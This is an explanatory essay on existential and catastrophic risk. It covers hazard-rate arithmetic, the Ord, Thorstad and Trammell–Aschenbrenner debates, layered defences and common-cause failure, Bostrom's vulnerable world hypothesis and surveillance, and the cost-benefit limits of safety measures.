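In the earlier invented world with 1,000 capable people, one attempt in ten succeeds and the hazard is about 1% a year. If the number of capable people doubles every decade and their willingness does not change, the chance of success has to halve every decade, or fall by about 6.7% a year, just to keep the hazard at 1%. A constant 1% hazard still makes catastrophe certain eventually. To put the hazard on the halving path, the chance of success has to fall by 56% a decade, or about 8% a year.

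After a century of such doubling, there would be about a thousand times as many capable people. The chance of success would have to fall from one in ten to about one in 10,000 to hold the hazard steady, and to about one in 41,000 to stay on the halving path. Defenders would have to achieve this while attackers' tools were also improving.

The number of capable people cannot double forever. Starting from 1,000 and doubling every ten years, it would pass today's world population after about 230 years. Once it stopped growing, defenders would no longer have to offset that growth, but willingness to attack or the chance of success would still have to keep falling. If fear of arrest halves the chance that a capable person tries, the hazard halves, just as it would if better defences halved the chance of success. But deterrence does little against people who want to die in the attack, so willingness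 may also have a minimum above zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which a small difference in growth rates determines whether catastrophe is avoidable. Dangerous technology grows like (1 + t)^k, while safeguards improve at a fixed pace and multiply the hazard by 1/(1 + t)². The yearly hazards add up to a finite total only if k is below 1. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and k is 0.5, the total risk for all time is about 2%. If k is 1.5, the yearly hazard still falls toward zero, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 54% over 1,000 years and 14% over 10,000, and it keeps falling toward zero. Speeding up dangerous technology without speeding up the safeguards can therefore make an avoidable catastrophe inevitable.

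### Ord's risk budget

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the goal of a permanently low total risk "existential security". He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an irreversible collapse or dystopia. According to the passages quoted in *What is existential security*, he does not think the risk can or should reach zero. He wants humanity to treat risk as a budget for its entire future, with each generation using as little of it as possible.

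With a constant existential risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which Ord notes is only 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth of its value each century, the chance of never having an existential catastrophe would be slightly over 90%.

Ord gives two reasons why making the risk fall fast enough may be easier than it sounds. First, some work, such as building institutions that investigate new dangers, lowers the risk in many later centuries as well as the present one, so a constant effort could make the risk keep falling. Second, there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, in which case new hazards would eventually stop appearing.

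However, Ord's 90% applies only after the risk has fallen to 1% per century. He puts the risk for the present century at one in six. If it fell from that level by a tenth each century, the chance of lasting safety would be only about 17%. If it dropped to 1% next century and then declined at the same rate, the chance would be about 75%. Most of the improvement comes from the sudden drop, so the case for existential security depends on what could cause such a drop.

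### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, doubts that anyone has explained such a drop. *High risk, low reward* addresses people who believe both that existential risk is very high this century and that reducing it has astronomical value because humanity's future could be long. Thorstad argues that the first belief counts against the second. Humanity can expect almost a thousand more centuries if the risk stays at 0.1% per century, but only four if it stays at 20%, so at the higher risk, preventing a catastrophe now saves only a short future.

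The two beliefs fit together if humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high for a while and then becomes very low. Thorstad shows that the dangerous period has to be short. At 20% per century, the chance of reaching the end is 64% if it lasts two centuries, 33% if it lasts five, and about 1% if it lasts twenty. The later risk also has to be tiny. Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a tenth:

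| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk per century | Value of the cut, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 0.1% | 16 |
| 2 centuries | 1% | 1.6 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1% | 0.4 |

The first row assumes that the risk falls 200-fold within two centuries. People who think the present risk is high usually point to how destructive technology has become. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk might rise.

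*High risk, low reward* examines several explanations for a fall in risk. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped humanity would become wise enough to control its powers, and Ord hopes it will develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds these hopes too vague to support a drop of this size. A country with 5% of the world's people might ignore the other 95% when deciding how much to spend on safety. If all countries acted as one, it would give safety at most twenty times as much weight, a large gain but much less than the argument requires.

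Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid strike on Earth, but Ord puts the natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, out of a total risk of one in six. Someone who could release a pathogen across the Earth could probably also get it to Mars. Thorstad leaves aside the idea that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing other risks.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) gives another reason to state risks per period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had calculated that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be enormously valuable if humanity could otherwise last a billion years. That reduction is harder to achieve than it sounds. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance (one-millionth of a percent) of lasting a billion years, the risk has to stay below about two in a million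 per century. People alive today may be able to lower the risk for a few centuries, but they have much less control over the ten million centuries that Bostrom's calculation covers.

The same paper revises Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of biosecurity spending. They had considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1%. On their highest estimate of that risk, the programme would save a year of human life for between $0.13 and $5. When Thorstad included a total existential risk of 20% per century and left everything else the same, the cost rose to between $50 and $200, because many of the people saved from a pathogen would soon die of something else. His adjustment did not assume a time of perils, and much of the original value would return if the other risks fell too.

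Thorstad's argument shows that if the risk is high now, it must fall steeply for a long future to be likely, but not that such a fall is impossible. The argument also has less force against someone who thinks the present risk is low. If the risk started at 0.01% a year, or about 1% per century, halving it only every 700 years would keep the total risk near 10%.

### Will richer societies buy enough safety?

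Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the yearly risk could fall. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they should become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

In the model, technology allows a maximum level of consumption, A, which grows at a constant rate. Society consumes a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous activities or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is:

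hazard = δ × A^α × x^β

Here δ is a constant, α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much consuming a smaller share reduces it. If β is 2, halving the share consumed cuts the hazard to a quarter. The planner who chooses x cares about the future but discounts it, as economists usually assume.

While society is poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, the planner starts to give up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard eventually declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve some economists have proposed for pollution. The model produces a time of perils without assuming people become wiser.

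Survival depends on two conditions. The first is that β is greater than α, which means that the hazard would fall if society froze its consumption and spent all further growth on safety. If β is no greater than α, society can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink toward zero.

The other condition concerns γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 35% as much to them. The long-run result depends on whether γ is above 1:

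| γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of lasting safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Levels off above zero | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

The planner keeps spending on safety until the welfare lost by giving up another 1% of consumption equals the welfare gained by cutting the hazard by 1%. The loss is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, and the gain is proportional to the hazard times the value of the future. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so as consumption grows, the value of the future levels off while the loss from giving up 1% of consumption keeps shrinking. The hazard must also shrink to keep the loss and gain equal. When γ is 1, the value of the future grows linearly, and the hazard follows the same kind of curve as the slowing path.

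In an illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2, growth and the discount rate both at 2% a year, and today's hazard at 0.1% a year. The values for γ, growth and the discount rate are central estimates from economics. With these values, the hazard rises for about 25 years before it starts to fall. By their formula, it eventually falls by 0.4% a year, which halves it about every 170 years, while consumption still grows by 0.8% a year. Even with policy that is optimal by the planner's standards, the chance of lasting safety, counting only human-caused catastrophes, is about 65%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

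The 65% is not a forecast, because α and β were chosen partly to make the illustration clear. In the abstract of an earlier version, Aschenbrenner (2020) also warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth greatly increases the danger and safety research quickly brings diminishing returns. The survival conditions therefore describe what would have to be true about technology and people's preferences, but do not establish that it is true.

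### Objections to the growth model

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calls Aschenbrenner's 2020 model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but finds several problems with it. In that version, consumption creates the risk, but the greatest fears concern technologies such as engineered pathogens. Moving workers into safety may also achieve little until someone invents the right tools, and some safety tools are themselves dangerous. For example, a device that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also send one toward it.

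Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers Thorstad's criticism. In it, the hazard depends directly on the level of technology and can still fall. The model handles safety tools that add to the danger less well, because every sacrifice in it reduces the hazard.

His other objection is harder to answer. The hazard falls because the planner chooses the best policy, but no such planner exists. Safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. Politicians also face elections long before most of the benefits arrive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could keep the hazard from falling. It considers a path on which the hazard rises slowly as consumption grows. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year and rose by 0.1 percentage points each century, the chance of getting through 1,000 years safely would be about 0.25%,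 compared with 37% at a constant 0.1%.

Present spending suggests that policy is well short of optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think this greatly understates the real effort because it omits regulation and spending that also has other aims. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on that risk alone would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that is hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A society can become richer without making the sacrifices that the model assumes.

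Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reduce or reverse their results. They claim only that if governments eventually weigh safety against consumption sensibly, growth will make this happen sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains why this can favour faster growth. Each year may be riskier, but there are fewer dangerous years before society is rich enough to pay for safety. In the illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of lasting safety by about 0.7 percentage points. In the later, 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

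In a forum discussion of the 2020 version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the yearly risk would probably fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. In the main model, the yearly risk would stay constant, so stopping growth would eventually guarantee catastrophe. Which view is right depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if the danger comes from invention, faster growth could raise or lower risk. For pathogens, both sources of danger seem to matter. Stopping research would prevent new methods, but existing ones would remain available, and more people could still learn them.

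### Catastrophes that can happen again

The finite-sum condition is about the chance that an event never happens. That is the right standard for extinction, which can happen only once, but it is too strict for disasters from which people can recover. The experts' median estimate for a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people is 0.3% a year. At that rate, there would be an average of three such epidemics every 1,000 years, and a 95% chance of at least one. The deaths would be terrible, but humanity would continue.

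Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* retells an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because people could rebuild over several centuries after the first. For recoverable disasters, the useful measures are how often they happen and how much harm each does.

People can also learn from a disaster they survive, as governments did when they adopted the 100 Days Mission after COVID-19. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe starts at 1% a year and each catastrophe leads to reforms that halve it. The average wait would be 100 years for the first catastrophe, another 200 for the second and another 400 for the third. About six or seven catastrophes would occur in 10,000 years, compared with about 100 without the reforms.

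Learning in this way is not enough if any of the catastrophes could kill everyone. The hazard in the example falls roughly along the slowing path, so catastrophes keep happening, though less and less often. If each has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the chance that humanity survives the first seven is about 70%, and it approaches zero as more occur. If the reforms after each catastrophe also halve the chance that the next one kills everyone, the chance of surviving them all is about 90%.

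The lessons also have to last. If people forget so much between catastrophes that the hazard returns to 1% each time, it doesn't decline in the long run. And people have to learn enough from smaller disasters to prevent extinction the first time.

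## What risk remains behind several layers of defence, and what would it cost to reduce it?

Most plans for lowering the yearly risk use several defences in a row. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic might have to get past checks on DNA orders, a police investigation, early detection, respirators and a vaccine. If each of the five stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, and they fail independently, one attack in 100,000 succeeds (0.1^5).

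That figure depends heavily on independence. A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several layers at once. If there is a 1% chance of one that defeats all five, then:

P(attack succeeds) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1^5 ≈ 1%

The risk is now about a thousand times higher, although each layer is as good as before.

| Layers | Attacks that succeed if layers fail independently | With a 1% chance of a common-cause failure |
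|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

When the common cause is included, the fourth and fifth layers barely reduce the risk. A defender with three good layers could cut the risk from 1.1% to 0.6% by halving the chance of the common cause, but only to 1.01% by adding a fourth layer.

### What can defeat every layer at once

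A backup component generally lowers the chance of failure. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, point out that it halves that chance, as some managers believe, only if the components fail independently, which they rarely do.

In computer security, layers of defence may fail together because they share software. A company might run its firewall, antivirus program and activity logs from one management console, and an intruder who takes over the console can switch off all three.

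An insider starts behind most of the layers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. The 2001 anthrax letters were also an insider attack, if the FBI identified the right sender. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan says background checks do not solve this problem, though organisations often assume they do.

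Several layers can also rest on one wrong assumption. If DNA checks, diagnostic tests and vaccine stocks all rely on the same list of known pathogens, a pathogen missing from the list may get past all three. And a severe epidemic could strain many defences at once by making nurses, police officers and respirator makers ill.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes between failures that spread from one component to another and failures with a common outside cause. The two need different remedies. Putting defences on separate networks can stop a failure from spreading, but it does not protect against a flaw in a program that every network runs.

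### When the safeguard causes the failure

Engineers added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted, according to Dulac, Marais and Leveson's *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011).

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both "interactively complex" and "tightly coupled". Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects the others, so operators have little time to respond. Perrow concluded that extra safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the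 meltdown.

Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) applies similar reasoning to the guards that American officials were adding at nuclear sites after 11 September 2001. In its aircraft example, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, a second engine can keep a plane flying if the first stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the first. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures disable every engine. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing, and any one can keep the plane in the air, the chance of losing the plane is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two, 1.2% with three and 1.6% with four.

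People can also become less careful when they know there is a backup. Guards may relax because others are watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had two sealing rings in a critical rocket joint. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior managers dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second ring. Both rings failed in the cold, and the shuttle exploded.

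The strength of these effects is uncertain. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data show how strong the effect is. If each additional guard instead lowers effectiveness by 15% of its current value, protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, protection approaches 100%.

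Bunn adds that one traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards but would matter much less in a force of twenty. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for common-cause failure and shirking, two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but not for the third, overconfidence.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's criticism of backups but think he was too pessimistic about safety, because designers have better options than backups, such as removing a hazard, simplifying a system or separating its parts. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. Mozilla took a similar approach when it made Firefox's prototypes unchangeable, which removed a route of attack without adding another layer of defence.

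### What the remaining risk consists of

Defenders usually measure a layer's strength against ordinary attackers who use known methods, while the layer is working properly. Apart from common-cause failures, most of the residual risk comes from attacks that involve unusual attackers, unknown methods, or a layer that is not working properly.

Some attacks use unknown methods. Suppose five layers of defence together stop all but one in 100,000 of the attacks they cover. If one attack in 1,000 uses a method that none of the layers covers, and all of these attacks succeed, they account for about 100 times as many successes as all the others combined.

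Some attackers are far more capable than the rest. Suppose each layer stops only half the attempts by the most skilled 1% of attackers, such as hackers who work for a state. These attackers would get through all five layers 3% of the time and account for about 97% of all successful attacks. An insider who starts behind four of the layers has only one to pass, and would succeed 10% of the time.

Lapses in maintenance also raise the risk. If each layer is out of order a tenth of the time, independently of the others, the attack success rate rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 4,000. If one budget cut disables all five layers at once for a tenth of the time, the rate rises to about one in 10.

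Separate tests of each layer would miss most of this, but mock attacks on the whole system can reveal more. At American nuclear sites, guards fight pretend attackers using laser-tag-style weapons. Bunn considers these exercises very valuable for finding weaknesses, even though the guards know when they will happen.

### Limiting access to tools and knowledge

Restrictions on dangerous tools reduce the number of people who can attack, so they can help even when nobody knows which method an attacker would choose. Bostrom suggests in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for researchers, who would then not need their own synthesis machines. Laboratories could also check the backgrounds of staff who do the most dangerous work.

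Restricting what attackers can learn or obtain works best when an attack needs rare equipment, because scientists elsewhere can rediscover a secret and governments cannot recall materials that are already widely available. A scientist who wants colleagues not to publish a dangerous idea may also have to explain it to them. Restrictions slow useful research, and they give the few people who keep their access more power to do harm.

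AI companies and governments also have to decide whether to act before the evidence is conclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

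### Building defences before attacks

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders. The Course Correct, the blog that published *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, makes the case for it. Engineers make most technologies safer by releasing early versions and learning from their failures, but nobody can safely do that with an engineered pandemic. Rules for DNA synthesisers are hard to enforce, whereas widely available vaccines and treatments would make it harder for anyone to cause a pandemic.

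Bostrom's related principle, "differential technological development", is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people eventually invent them all. Suppose a new weapon brings a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until there is a defence against it. The total risk is about 5% if the defence comes five years after the weapon, but only 1% if it comes one year after.

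Physical barriers to infection are a good candidate for defence because they do not depend on which pathogen is spreading. But for some dangers, an adequate defence may be much harder to invent than the attack, or may not exist. Governments also have to pay for defences before they can see the danger. Some tools, such as AI that finds software flaws, help attackers as well as defenders.

### Deterrence and recovery

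Deterrence makes people less willing to attack. If an attack would bring a criminal $1 million, and the punishment is as bad for them as losing $10 million, then they should expect to lose more than they gain whenever the chance of being identified is above 10%. This calculation fails for someone who intends to die in the attack, because no later punishment matters to them. Bostrom therefore considers deterrence inadequate against a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police caught every attacker.

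Deterrence also fails when investigators cannot identify the attacker. Scientists still disagree about the origins of the 1977 influenza pandemic and of COVID-19, so a deliberate release might be just as hard to trace. A government that has promised to retaliate may then punish the wrong country.

Recovery measures make an attack less harmful but not less frequent. If an attack that would kill ten million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. Better hospitals and emergency supplies that save half of those people would reduce it to 50,000. Defenders can prepare these measures without foreseeing how an attack will happen. As Dulac and colleagues observe, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

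Recovery comes too late for the first victims and is impossible after extinction. It can also fail for the same reason as the system it is meant to restore. For example, an intruder who takes over a company's network can destroy the original data and any backups kept on that network.

### Bostrom's urn

Each of these measures works against some dangers and fails against others. Bostrom asks what could protect civilisation from a dangerous invention that nobody has foreseen. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put back a ball it has drawn.

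It is lucky that nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. If people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery, individuals could have destroyed cities, and governments could not have controlled access to such common materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

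- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a very serious crime.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

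He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual causes it | Nuclear weapons made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation | A nuclear war in which whoever strikes first survives |
| 2b | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
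| 0 | People use a technology after ordinary care, unaware of its hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

A pathogen could create a Type 1 vulnerability without being especially easy to make, because one successful attempt could kill billions. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that deadly, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

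He also argues that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5–10%. When successful attacks are rare, halving the number of attackers halves the risk. But if attackers would otherwise cause an average of ten catastrophes a year, halving their number still leaves an average of five, and the chance of at least one in a given year is still over 99%.

Bostrom's range comes from uncertainty about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. He treats each tenfold interval, such as 1–10 or 10–100, as about equally likely to contain that number. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, that gap covers about three-tenths of a tenfold interval, so if the uncertainty spans three to six intervals, the risk falls by 5–10%.

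### His case for surveillance and global governance

Bostrom concludes that a general defence against Type 1 vulnerabilities would require extremely effective preventive policing. In his illustrative "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year.

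Policing individuals would not stop a government from launching a first strike, so addressing Type 2a vulnerabilities requires global governance that can prevent one. A dangerous enough pathogen could require both policing and global governance, because if one country refused to monitor its citizens, someone there could release a disease that killed people everywhere.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the more probable it is, the stronger the case for surveillance and global governance, but he does not judge whether that case outweighs the objections. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as better oversight of biology laboratories.

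He doubts that governments could safely wait for a clear warning. Once someone published an easy method of mass destruction, governments might have only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build. They might therefore have to build one in advance and leave most of its powers unused.

### The danger of lasting tyranny

A government could use such a system to stay in power indefinitely. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, no independent country would remain where people could try something better. Like layers of defence, separate countries provide some protection against each other's political mistakes, but under a world government the same mistake could affect everyone.

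Ord's definition of existential risk includes irreversible dystopia, so the risk of lasting tyranny should be added to the risk of catastrophic attack. If surveillance cut the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack from 0.1% to 0.01% but created a 0.05% yearly risk of permanent tyranny, the total risk over a century would fall from about 10% to 6%. If the yearly risk of tyranny were 0.2%, the total would instead rise to about 19%, and nobody has good evidence for either tyranny figure.

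False alarms would be another problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that punishment cannot deter. At one in a million, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them. If the system wrongly identified one innocent person in 1,000 as a plotter, it would accuse eight million people, or 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of several great cities, many people would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate no higher than one in 10,000.

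His replies concern how and when to build the system. Using it could require permission from several independent groups, and software could hide information that officers did not need. A careful project begun in calm times might also pre-empt a more dangerous one that a government would rush to build in a crisis. These safeguards could lower the risk of abuse, but only while those in charge cannot remove them.

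Surveillance could also worsen conflict between states. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own citizens.

### Do better defences make states safer?

The Course Correct supports some defensive technology but criticises "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety mainly requires inventing defences faster. It argues that people who worry about catastrophic risks neglect political institutions, which can build alliances, investigate dangers and stop threats before an attack. It is clear who the defender is when a lone terrorist has a pathogen, but less clear when two rival states may each consider attacking first.

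Suppose attacking Nationplace costs Countryland three times what Nationplace spends on defence, but defending against Nationplace costs Countryland six times what Nationplace spends on attack. Defence is therefore twice as expensive for Countryland as attack, which gives it a reason to strike first. The essay multiplies the two attacker-to-defender cost ratios, 3:1 and 1:6, to get a "compound" balance of 1:2, which favours attack. If Countryland improves its defences until the second ratio is 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1 and favours defence.

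A smaller improvement might not be enough, since the compound balance would still favour attack at 1:4. According to the essay, a defence against one rival can also alarm or tempt another, and an alliance might remove the danger more cheaply. The essay gives no figures for spending on defensive technology or political institutions, so its claim that people neglect institutions is a judgement.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe examine how the balance affects states' welfare in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. In their simplest model, two states each have yearly resources of 1 and spend a share a on arms. In peace, they divide disputed issues worth g a year. The winner of a war gets all of g, gains the loser's territory, worth k a year, and no longer needs arms. The war costs the winner c a year. Each year counts for δ times as much as the year before. Their payoffs imply that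 a state gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour if its chance of winning is above:

(δ(1 − a) + g/2) / (g − c + δ(1 + k))

If δ is 0.9, g is 0.2, c is 0.1 and k is 0.5, that chance must be above 57% when states spend 20% of their resources on arms. When they spend 40%, the threshold falls to 44%. An armed peace can become so expensive that a state prefers to gamble on a war that would end it.

In the later versions of the model, states choose how much to arm. When defence has a large advantage, a small army is enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, each state needs more arms to deter the other, and past some point war breaks out. States fare worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where they spend heavily on arms and wars are long and destructive. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but short, and the winner can stop arming.

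Bressler and his co-authors give the example of China's Warring States period (475 to 221 BC), which ended after better siege technology and military organisation helped Qin Shi Huang conquer the other states in nine years. They urge caution, because leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to be quick, as Japan did in China in 1937. They also think peaceful unification is better than conquest.

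The model suggests that some small shifts toward defence may not help rival states. It is a poor guide to engineered pandemics, because someone who releases a pathogen to kill everyone does not win territory and then disarm, and better respirators would not start an arms race with that person.

### When to stop

A defender should stop adding measures when the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents is worth, or would create more risk than it removes. Suppose a catastrophe would kill ten million people and a government is willing to pay $1 million to save a life. Preventing the catastrophe is worth $10 trillion, and each reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly risk is worth $1 billion a year. The figures below are invented, and "risk added" means the risk of something equally bad, such as lasting tyranny or a crime by an insider.

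| Next measure | Yearly risk removed (percentage points) | Yearly risk added (percentage points) | Value of the net reduction per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators for essential workers | 0.05 | 0 | $5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Stricter checks on DNA orders | 0.02 | 0 | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Armed guards at every biology laboratory | 0.005 | 0.001 | $0.4 billion | $3 billion |
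| Universal surveillance | 0.1 | 0.15 | –$5 billion | $1,000 billion |

The government should buy only the first two measures. The guards would prevent some harm but cost too much, and surveillance would be a mistake even if it were free.

Different estimates could change these conclusions. If each measure removed ten times as much risk and nothing else changed, the guards would be worth $4.9 billion a year and the government should hire them. Surveillance would then remove more risk than it added, but would still cost far more than it was worth. For a catastrophe that could end humanity, a value based on ten million deaths would be much too low, and a higher one could make even surveillance worth its cost.

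The stopping point also depends on who pays. The Gordon–Loeb budget limit applies to a firm's own losses, so a firm that follows it may stop spending well before society would want. American regulators specify how strong an attack each nuclear site must be able to defeat. Bunn describes this as a political decision about how much operators must pay and how much of the remaining risk everyone else must accept.

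When estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold, a government can start with measures that are easy to reverse and worthwhile even if the low estimates are right. It can give away surplus respirators, for example, but the people who control a surveillance system may refuse to dismantle it if it turns out to be unnecessary.
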